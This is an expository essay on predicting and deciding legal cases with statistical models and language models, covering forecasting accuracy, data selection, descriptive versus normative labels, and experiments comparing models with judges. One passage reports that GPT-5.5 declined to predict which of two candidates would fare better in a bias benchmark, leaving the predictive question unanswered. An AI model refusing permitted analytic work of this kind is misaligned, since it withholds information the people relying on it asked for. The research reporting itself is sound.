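The giveaway phrases alone were enough to outscore doctoral students in employment law, who scored about 51 on the same summaries. But the classifier did almost as well when it never had access to those phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can use published judgments if they check them for such cues.

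That may be too generous, because the list of giveaways was not very reliable. A law professor who checked a sample agreed with the language model on only 53% of phrases. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", is also how lawyers name a common type of wage claim. Other revealing phrases may have stayed in the data and contributed to the score of 61.6.

### Where forecasting stands

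The best recent evidence comes from forecasts made while cases were still open. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states, making a new forecast at every filing from only what was then on record. They trained their model on the cases that began earliest and tested it on the latest fifth. The model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, and it was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement.

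The model was much more accurate when it assigned a high probability to an outcome. When that probability was above 90%, its forecasts were right 97% of the time for wins and 95% of the time for losses, but only about one filing in twenty received such a forecast. More detailed information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts in fairly clear cases but barely improved them in the hardest ones. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the hardest cases are hard because the law is unsettled or because the parties know things that are not in the court file.

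Forecasting legal decisions remains hard with language models. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave seven models the facts of French decisions, mostly from the country's highest civil and criminal court, and asked them to predict the outcome. They were right 30% to 41% of the time, while always choosing the most common outcome would have been right 32% of the time. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three other leading models of 2025 on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. Newer models may do better on both tasks.

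A language model tested on old cases may also have read about the result during training, or may find it in a search. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), the forecast of a disability benefits case was supposed to use only information from before 4 June 2018, but the evidence listed for it included a petition to the Supreme Court dated 1 October 2018. The safest test is to record predictions for pending cases and wait for the decisions, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend.

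### A perfect prediction of an unlawful practice

Even without these technical problems, a model that predicted every decision correctly could still get the law wrong. Take the invented allowance for residents with an income under 1,000 a month, and suppose that the statute does not require a fixed address. An authority has 1,000 past applications, and its officials routinely refuse everyone without an address, which is unlawful.

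| Applicants | Number | Entitled by law | Granted by officials | Granted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fixed address | 800 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Without a fixed address | 200 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 560 | 560 |

The model reproduces the officials' decisions exactly, so it scores 100% on the usual test. Its decisions match the law for 860 of the 1,000 people, or 86%: all 800 with an address and the 60 without one who were not entitled. The other 140 people were entitled but had no address, and the model wrongly refuses all of them.

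A second model that followed the statute perfectly would grant the allowance to all 700 entitled people. It would match the officials' decisions in only 86% of cases, so an engineer comparing the two models' test scores would choose the unlawful one. More data of the same kind would not help, because they would reflect the same habit among the officials.

Deleting the address from the data might help, but only by luck. The model could then no longer distinguish the 140 entitled people without an address from the 560 with one. Officials granted the allowance to 560 of these 700 people, so the model would estimate a probability of 0.8 for each of them, and an authority that granted every application above 0.5 would treat them all lawfully. If instead 560 had no address and 140 had one, the estimate would be 0.2 and the authority would refuse them all. In practice, the model could often infer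 who has no address from other information, such as a missing electricity bill.

Officials know from the start whether an applicant has an address, and this affects what they decide. By contrast, a forecaster would not have a phrase like "claimant failed to" before the judgment. "Refused" is a correct forecast for a homeless applicant, and it becomes a legal mistake only when the authority uses it as its decision.

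### Why a prediction does not justify a decision

Suppose the authority refuses a woman who has no address but is legally entitled to what she claims. If she asks why, she could get a true answer from the model's data, that officials have refused every applicant like her. This explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. A justification would have to connect her circumstances to the statute, and the statute supports her claim.

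Medvedeva and McBride make the same distinction when they discuss explainable models. Many such models highlight the words that contributed most to a prediction. In the allowance case, an accurate explanation of this kind would highlight "no fixed address". This would help a lawyer looking for the officials' mistake, but it would not give the authority a legal ground for refusing. Medvedeva and McBride argue that if a system decides cases, its explanations must be grounded in law, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the output was justified or on what basis to challenge it.

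Defenders of prediction can point out that lawyers also argue from past decisions. Lera and colleagues found that the five most informative features in their study all recorded how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases, and they compare this to reasoning by analogy. But lawyers give precedents different weight. A single decision by a higher court can settle a question for every court below it, and its authority depends on the court's reasons and on whether the decision is still good law. The 140 refusals have no such authority, no matter how often officials repeat them. A count of similar outcomes can't distinguish a binding ruling from an unlawful habit unless someone has recorded the difference.

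McBride goes further in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, arguing that neither an accurate output nor a display of reasoning steps is evidence that a system reasons legally. This is right about accuracy on past decisions, because a system could predict them just as well by learning the officials' habit as by learning the statute. But the claim is too strong if it covers all outputs, because passing the test on pairs of cases would be some evidence that a system was tracking legal reasons.

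### Cases missing from the record

Many disputes leave no decision that researchers can use. In 2015 the Strasbourg court gave 891 judgments on the merits, but it rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications without reporting them. Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that text analysis cannot cover those cases. A model trained on the published judgments is therefore of little use to someone deciding whether to apply, because most applications fail before they reach a judgment on the merits.

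Criminal law has a similar gap. Prediction datasets contain only people whom prosecutors charged, so models trained on them learn nothing from cases that prosecutors dropped for lack of evidence. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested leading language models on the prosecutor's decision whether to charge. The models did substantially worse on this than on predicting judgments in cases that had reached court.

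In civil cases, the parties affect which disputes reach a judge. In a well-known economic model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, disputes go to trial when the two sides disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances, which is most likely in borderline cases. But Lera and colleagues found that very predictable and very unpredictable cases both settled less often than those in between. For the very predictable cases, this is perhaps because a defendant who is certain to lose may not bother to respond. Either way, published judgments are not a random sample of legal disputes.

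Selection can also hide an unlawful practice. Suppose people without an address learn that officials refuse them the allowance, and only 20 of them apply the next year, 14 of them entitled, alongside 800 people with an address. If officials decide as before, a perfect predictor's output now conflicts with the law in only 14 of 820 cases, so its agreement with the law rises from 86% to about 98%. The rate rises because most people without an address have stopped applying, although officials treat those who do apply no better.

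### When the law changes after training

Suppose that parliament raises the income limit from 1,000 to 1,200 on 1 July. A model fitted to decisions up to June will keep refusing people who earn 1,100, and the authority cannot retrain it on 1 July because no decisions under the new limit exist yet. If officials decide the first few thousand claims themselves, they will produce training data that reflects the new limit. But if the authority lets the old model decide, that model's refusals will become the training data, and the next model will learn the repealed limit. Medvedeva and McBride warn more generally that the law might stagnate if judges followed systems trained on past decisions.

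Courts can also change their behaviour without any new statute. For most of its history the US Supreme Court upheld more decisions than it reversed, but in the 35 terms before the study by Katz and colleagues it reversed in 63% of cases. Someone relying on the most common outcome since 1791 would still have predicted that the court would uphold a decision.

Language models can at least take the new law as input. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual remedy for outdated training, which is to have the system look up current statutes and cases in a database before it answers. The system must then work out which version of the law governs the case, usually the one in force when the relevant events happened.

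Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether nine language models could name the right provision in the right version of the law, using Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several older statutes in 2021, but some of the disputes still fell under the old ones. At their stronger reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the older law did. Most of their errors were applying the new code to a case governed by the older law.

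When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the old law or the new, they were right at least 88% of the time, so a lack of relevant knowledge does not explain their errors. A hint about the issue raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. The models' mistake was to prefer the newer law. The code was already in force when developers trained them, so the experiment does not show what happens when the law changes after training. It does suggest that giving a model the current statute will not be enough if the model must also identify that an older one governs the case.

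### Using prediction to audit decisions

Prediction has a use that does not require anyone to follow the predictions. An auditor could fit a model to the authority's past decisions and compare applicants who are alike in every respect that the statute makes relevant. For entitled applicants the result would be

P(granted | entitled, address) = 560/560 = 1

P(granted | entitled, no address) = 0/140 = 0

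The statute gives no reason for this difference, so the auditor has found the unlawful practice. The model is useful here because it accurately reproduces the officials' behaviour, which also made it dangerous as a decision-maker. Real decisions are less tidy, but the same method applies. If legally irrelevant information improves a forecast that already accounts for the relevant facts, the auditor has a reason to investigate. Medvedeva and McBride mention that Daniel Chen and Jess Eagel improved predictions by adding seemingly unrelated data, such as the weather and news trends.

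The same approach could test whether results depend on which judge hears a case. Lera and colleagues found that information about judges and law firms added little to their forecasts once the model had the case file and the results of similar cases. This is mildly reassuring, but they caution that the other data may already reflect a judge's influence. An average over many courts could also hide a few judges who decide very differently from their colleagues.

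Medvedeva and McBride oppose allowing or requiring judges to check a proposed decision against a prediction. The allowance example shows why this would be risky. If an official were the first to follow the statute and grant a homeless woman's claim, that decision would look abnormal, and a warning from the system might persuade the official to refuse. An audit avoids this risk if the auditor looks for patterns in many past decisions and judges them by the statute.

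The auditor therefore has to know what the statute requires, and the records have to show who had an address. People who never applied will be missing from the audit. Comparing groups reveals only unequal treatment, so it would miss a mistake that affected everyone alike. Robodebt's averaging formula treated the same annual total the same way for everyone, so an audit for inconsistency could have found nothing wrong with it.

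## Can a learning system tell what is done from what ought to be done?

An auditor who looks for unlawful habits in an agency's records has to distinguish what officials do from what the statute requires of them. The model that copied the refusals of homeless applicants could show only what officials did. Engineers who distrust such records can pay people to relabel cases. They can ask these people only about the facts and let a program apply the rule, which seems safest, or ask them to apply the rule themselves. An experiment from 2023 found that the two methods produce different verdicts, and that asking only about facts usually leads to harsher ones.

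### Labels for facts and labels for violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment rules and forum guidelines. An item breaks a code if it has any of three features.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points |
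| Meal | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Pet (dogs) | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | About 20 points |
| Comment | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

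Logically, the two procedures should agree. To compare them, the researchers calculated, for each item, the share of people in each condition whose answers amounted to "violation". The table gives the average size of the difference in percentage points. The descriptive share was higher on average in all four settings, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

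Some of this could come from how violations were counted, since three separate questions give a person three chances to report one. But people who knew the code also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often than people who didn't.

The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The figure for comments is weak evidence on its own, because a test at this level can flag up to 5% of items by chance. But with only 20 people in each condition, the test would also miss many smaller differences. Disagreement was greatest on unclear items. Among meals whose features were disputed by at least a fifth of the descriptive labellers, 63% got significantly different verdicts.

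Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because people in the normative condition knew more about the context. "High skin exposure", for example, may mean one thing for an office and another for a night out. They added a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, and the gap remained. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. Asking about the violation after the features, or about compliance instead of violation, made no significant difference either.

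The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps would probably be smaller for a random sample of dogs or lunches. But a system that enforces rules also has to decide the arguable cases.

### Why an if-then rule does not repair factual labels

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested both on new items, using people's direct judgments of violation as the right answers. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

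Suppose that 12 of 20 people call a dog large, but only 8 of 20 who know the pet code's ban on large dogs think the dog breaks it. A system that follows the majority of factual labels will report a violation, but one that follows the majority of direct judgments will not. The step from "large" to "violation" is logically valid, but the first system relies on the mistaken assumption that people apply the word "large" in the same way when they describe a dog as when they decide whether its owner may keep it.

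The study didn't test why people do this. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the mistake that harms someone. If a wrong finding of violation is twice as bad as a missed one, and p is the probability that the dog counts as large, then finding a violation has an expected loss of 2(1 − p) and finding none has an expected loss of p. Finding a violation has the smaller expected loss only when p is above 2/3. Someone who is 60% sure that the dog is large would therefore answer yes to "Is this dog large?" and no to "Does this dog break the code?"

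If that were the whole explanation, engineers could keep the factual labels and require stronger evidence before reporting a violation. But they would need people's direct judgments to know how much stronger, and the gap varied across settings and items. Hybrid systems that use a language model to extract facts for a solver could have the same problem if the model applies a word like "large" as people do when they are only describing something.

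The result supports the fairly hopeful conclusion that a system can learn to reproduce normative judgments if its data record those judgments. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, an article from a co-author's institute, takes the result as a warning that impartial data about the world are not enough to make AI sensitive to social norms.

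Direct judgments also have drawbacks. A classifier trained on them needs new ones whenever the code changes, and the people who give them can be wrong. Leniency towards the owner of a large dog may be a sensible response to doubt, or a failure to apply the rule as written, which Fuller's requirement of congruence forbids. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the crowd's direct judgments as the target, but they recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to limit bias rather than copying historical decisions, which may be biased. They also recommend disclosing the questions that labellers answered.

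It is unclear how far this applies to law. The labellers were online workers judging invented codes, and the classifiers were much smaller than current language models, which can take the text of a rule as input. Zewe reported in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, that the team wanted to repeat it with experts such as doctors or lawyers. No replication with legal experts seems to have appeared since.

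Lawyers might do better, because they are trained to separate findings of fact from conclusions of law. Yet legal institutions often don't require the findings to come first. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting what facts they found, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. They also cite a classic study by Simon and Mahan, in which jurors who first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to convict. An engineer therefore can't assume that asking about the facts always leads to harsher results.

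### Asking a language model both questions

A language model learns from text that mixes reports of what people do with claims about what they should do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models distinguish the two. Its Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark has 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications or circumstances, one from a historically privileged group (in most scenarios, a white man) and the other from a marginalised group. The researchers gave each model two versions of every scenario, one about who is likely to get the better outcome and one about who should get it.

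Another language model sorted the answers into those that treated the two people equally, those that favoured the privileged person and those that favoured the marginalised person. A human checker agreed with it on 98.8% of a sample of 720. The main measure is then

separation = (share of "should" answers that are equal) − (share of "likely" answers that are equal)

The maximum separation is +1, for a model that always predicts unequal treatment and never recommends it. A separation of zero means the model gives equal answers to both kinds of question at the same rate. In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 gave equal answers to every "should" question and to 5% of the "likely" questions, so its separation was 1.00 − 0.05 = +0.95. GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to every question of both kinds, so its separation was zero.

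The first column of figures below gives the averages over the six domains. The second gives the result after the researchers removed one instruction.

| Model | Separation | Separation without "You must select one candidate" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
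| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

That instruction ended the "should" prompt in 255 scenarios, including all those in hiring and housing, but the "likely" prompt had no such instruction. In those scenarios, a model could treat the candidates equally only by refusing to choose. The first column therefore partly measures how readily a model obeys an awkward instruction, and the second better shows whether it distinguishes the two questions. The models still differ greatly without the instruction. Several of them have since been replaced by newer models, so the size of the differences matters more than the ranking.

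Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in all 255 "should" answers, as the researchers wanted. Its separation was close to zero because it also declined to predict that either candidate would do better. Bhargava and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be reasonable caution, and their measure doesn't check whether a prediction is correct. But an auditor who wanted to know where discrimination was likely would learn nothing from such answers. The equal recommendations are also poor evidence that the model had responded to the word "should", since it gave the same answer when asked for a prediction.

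The average score can also be near zero when a model's predictions and recommendations often differ. Qwen3-32B predicted unequal treatment but recommended equal treatment in 21% of scenarios, and did the reverse in 15%. Its prediction and recommendation therefore differed in 36% of scenarios, but its average score was only +0.06 because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

### The candidate at the top of the list

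In the main experiment, the privileged candidate always came first. When Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order, no model's average separation changed by more than 0.15, and the ranking stayed the same. The order had a much larger effect on which candidate a model chose when it had to pick one.

To measure this, the researchers scored each unequal answer +1 if it favoured the privileged candidate and −1 if it favoured the other. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6's "should" answers strongly favoured whichever candidate came first. They averaged +0.68 when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when the order was reversed. Half the difference between these averages, about 0.80, measures the lean towards the first candidate. The +0.68 alone would look like serious discrimination, but half the sum of the two averages is about −0.11, a slight lean towards the marginalised candidate. All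 six models favoured the first candidate in forced choices. Once the researchers averaged out the order, all six leaned towards the marginalised candidate in hiring, by between 0.11 and 0.58.

A candidate's position on a list is as irrelevant as their surname, so the models failed part of the test for tracking legal reasons. Even if any choice between identical candidates is arbitrary, a coin toss gives both the same chance, whereas an employer who used the models on an alphabetical list would keep favouring the same end of the alphabet. The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be if one candidate were better qualified.

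The wording of the question mattered too. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing "should" made almost no difference, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. Removing "likely" from the other prompt cut GPT-OSS 120B's separation from +0.51 to +0.06, even though "In the real world" remained and people would probably still have read the question as one about prediction.

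*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that words such as "should" in a prompt strongly bias language models towards judging that an obligation exists. The word "should" is a poor guide to norms, because "the train should arrive at noon" states no obligation and many statutes impose duties without it.

### When ideals affect predictions

A model may also confuse the two questions less visibly, by describing people as behaving better than they do. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and ideal amounts of various things, such as daily hours of television, and for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 topics, the spontaneous number differed from the average in the direction of the ideal. This count is weak evidence because many of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the topic, including 3.7 for the calories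 a person eats in a day. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model 100 people's weekly hours, with grades showing whether more was better or worse. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous answers moved towards the hours with good grades.

The training that makes a language model helpful may strengthen this tendency. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained further to give responses that people approve of. It measured how well each model's probabilities for the possible choices matched 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons, and its advantage remained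 when the prompt explicitly asked the models to predict what a human would do.

The result reversed for simpler decisions. The further-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games with a single round and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. General damage from the extra training would not explain that pattern. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training moves predictions towards what people endorse, which helps when people behave that way and hurts when they bluff or retaliate. "Normative" here covers both socially approved conduct and the textbook solution to a game. All the models were open-weight, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

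Some models separate the two questions well. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The study asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. The models called reporting right in more than 90% of cases but predicted that people would report in about half, and less often when the offender was close to the witness. Their answers about what they would do themselves followed their moral judgments. The study had no data on how often people report such crimes, so the predictions may be inaccurate even though they differ from the moral judgments.

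A system that can tell what is done from what ought to be done may still misjudge what ought to be done. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open-source models rated violations of social norms as more wrong than people did. Most closed models came close to human ratings, while Claude rated the violations as less wrong.

### Is equal treatment the right standard?

Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment as the correct "should" answer because the candidates' stated qualifications are identical. They cite the American legal doctrine against disparate treatment, which bars employers from treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. They acknowledge that the standard is contested. A supporter of affirmative action may think an employer should choose the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal.

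They argue that their separation measure remains meaningful on either view. This overstates the measure's value. A model that always predicted that the privileged candidate would win and always recommended the other one would give opposite answers to the two questions, but both answers would be unequal, so its separation would be zero. Real models sometimes answer this way. In one hiring scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the privileged candidate would get an interview, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the marginalised candidate, and this pair of answers added nothing to its separation score.

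Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object more broadly to tests that reward identical treatment. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were based on the assumption that a model should ignore differences between groups. The law sometimes requires attention to those differences. In the United States, compulsory military service applies only to men. A shop that bans headwear may refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap, but American law requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab.

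Wang and colleagues classify questions about such laws as descriptive, because they are about what the law is, not whether it is good. They argue that questions about what ought to happen need an explicit statement of the values behind the expected answer. Their classification shows a gap in the experiments with language models. What an employer will probably do, what would be fairest and what the law requires are three different questions, and a prompt about who "should" get the job could be about either fairness or the law. A model could score well by applying its own idea of fairness, without understanding the employment law that binds the employer.

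## Do language models follow the law when they decide cases?

Testing whether a model follows the law or its own idea of fairness requires cases in which the two can conflict. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, took such cases from two earlier experiments on American federal judges. In each experiment, the judges received different versions of one dispute, which varied in the applicable law and in how likeable the parties were. This is close to the test for tracking legal reasons, because the decision should change with the law but not with how likeable a party is.

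### A war crimes appeal

The first case comes from a 2016 study by Spamann and Klöhn, in which 31 judges each decided an appeal modelled on one before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior commander of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported an army that attacked civilians. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Some judges received a real precedent that did not require this proof, which favoured upholding the conviction, while others received one that did, which favoured reversal. The researchers also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and in the other he showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

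In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. GPT-4o was OpenAI's most advanced model when they began the study. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The groups include 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later. The percentages are calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
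|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic defendant's. GPT-4o upheld 84% and 90%, a difference small enough to be chance. It did respond to precedent, upholding 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it did not. The students responded more strongly (92% and 60%). The judges upheld fewer convictions when the precedent supported them (65%) than when it did not (86%), but there were so few judges that this could also be chance. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o and the students were formalists and the judges were realists.

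That comparison is fair, but GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in three quarters of the runs in which the precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so even a formalist could lawfully reject it. The model may also have learned that appeal courts uphold most decisions, which is not a legal reason to uphold this one. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, its answers depended more on the precedent. This suggests that a learned tendency to uphold decisions was at least part of the explanation.

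Posner and Saran then tested six other models at two settings each, and GPT-4o at two more. In 12 of these 14 replications, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models, responded to precedent but not to sympathy. Its reported distance from the human groups implies that it upheld nearly every conviction when the precedent favoured conviction and almost none when the precedent favoured reversal. Older or weaker models were erratic. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent at one setting.

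The precedent and the trial judgment, which averaged 164,000 words, were too long for GPT-4o, so it first summarized them. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the subtle signs of the defendant's character. But they also report that those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The summaries are therefore a poor explanation for why its decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. They may have made the precedent's holding easier to find, although Gemini 3 Pro read the full documents and followed the precedent even more closely.

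### A choice between two states' laws

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2024) told 61 federal judges that Beatrice Parker had been severely injured in a car her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as the documents described it, capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

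Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a looser standard that Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived. In every version, the accident happened in one state and the parties lived in another. Klerman and Spamann also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

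In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the complete documents and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result, as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it in 52% of cases. Sympathy did not significantly affect the decisions of either GPT-5 or the judges.

| Court | Accident | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
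|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 passed the test for tracking legal reasons in this case. Moving the court from Wyoming to South Dakota changes the governing law but not the facts of the accident, and GPT-5 reversed its answer every time. It also applied the Kansas cap where the documents required it, although the Kansas Supreme Court had struck down the real cap in 2019.

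Most other models did less well. Gemini 3 Pro was right in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were right in 50%, about as often as the judges. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' home state in every run, regardless of which law governed the case, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

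### How large is the gap between judges and models?

The 100% and 52% figures should be compared with care, because the 61 judges were separate people, while the 200 runs are repeated answers from one model to eight versions of one case. The runs show that GPT-5 is consistent on these documents, but not that it would get other cases right. Posner and Saran accept this and say that they are measuring the model's average response. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when GPT-4.1 made the same mistake in every Wyoming run. If all of a state's courts relied on that model, every claimant in Parker's position would face that mistake, whereas a group of judges would at least have disagreed.

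The judges' rate also depends on who received which version. Of the 61 judges, 48 received South Dakota versions, which they found hardest. If all eight versions count equally, the judges' rate rises to 61%.

Klerman and Spamann wanted to learn whether judges obey a rule better than a standard. Their design can't show this, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. A judge who felt that the law of the place of the accident should apply would look obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota. Thirty-six judges applied that law, although it was correct for only 13 of them. The problem matters less for GPT-5, which got both kinds of case right.

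A more serious problem is that the South Dakota standard may allow more than one answer. Posner and Saran think the legal materials favour the parties' home state but do not require it, so a judge who chose the other state was not necessarily wrong. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the plaintiff's medical treatment all took place there. If such choices are lawful, the fairest comparison is in Wyoming, where GPT-5 was right in 100 of 100 runs and the judges in 10 of 13 cases. Two of the three judges who departed from the Wyoming rule cited a public policy exception to it.

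However, most of the South Dakota departures can't be justified as discretion. Of the 26 judges who rejected the law of the parties' home state, 14 wrote that the parties no longer shared a home state because the defendant had moved after the accident. This was a mistake, since the standard depends on where the parties lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

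The judges may also have been reluctant to apply the cap. They were right in 23 of the 33 cases where the law required full damages, but in only 9 of the 28 where it required the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who had just read a gruesome account of the plaintiff's injuries thought it unjust to cut her award by two thirds, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Both experiments were also easier for a model than real judging would be, because the parties' briefs set out the competing arguments, the relevant sources were provided, and there were only two possible answers. Models had more trouble when they had to write a whole judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners warned that the writing "looks legitimate until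 you read it carefully".

### Different answers to the same question

GPT-5 was consistent in a case where the documents pointed fairly clearly to one answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested harder cases in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They collected 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split, and had OpenAI's o1 condense each into the facts and the best arguments on both sides, with the names changed. They then put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, with the randomness of the models' output set as low as possible.

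Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as inconsistent if even one of 20 answers differed from the rest, and on many questions nearly all of GPT-4o's or Gemini 1.5's answers agreed. The researchers also tested o1, whose randomness they could not turn down, and found it inconsistent on 14 of 50 questions.

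The simplest check on whether a system is tracking legal reasons is to ask it the identical question twice, since neither the facts nor the law has changed. When a model gave conflicting answers, a legal expert who read pairs of them found no unsound analysis in any. The model had weighed the same considerations differently. In a case about commercial free speech, for example, it sometimes found that a restriction went further than necessary and sometimes found that it did not. A losing party would see respectable reasons and could not know that the model would have ruled the other way on another run.

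Human judges had disagreed about all these cases too, so an inconsistent model was not necessarily giving wrong answers. But which answer it gave depended on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal were also inconsistent. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 runs with settings that should have reproduced the original answers, 24 of the outcomes changed. The overall effect of precedent stayed about the same, but an individual defendant's conviction would depend on a single run.

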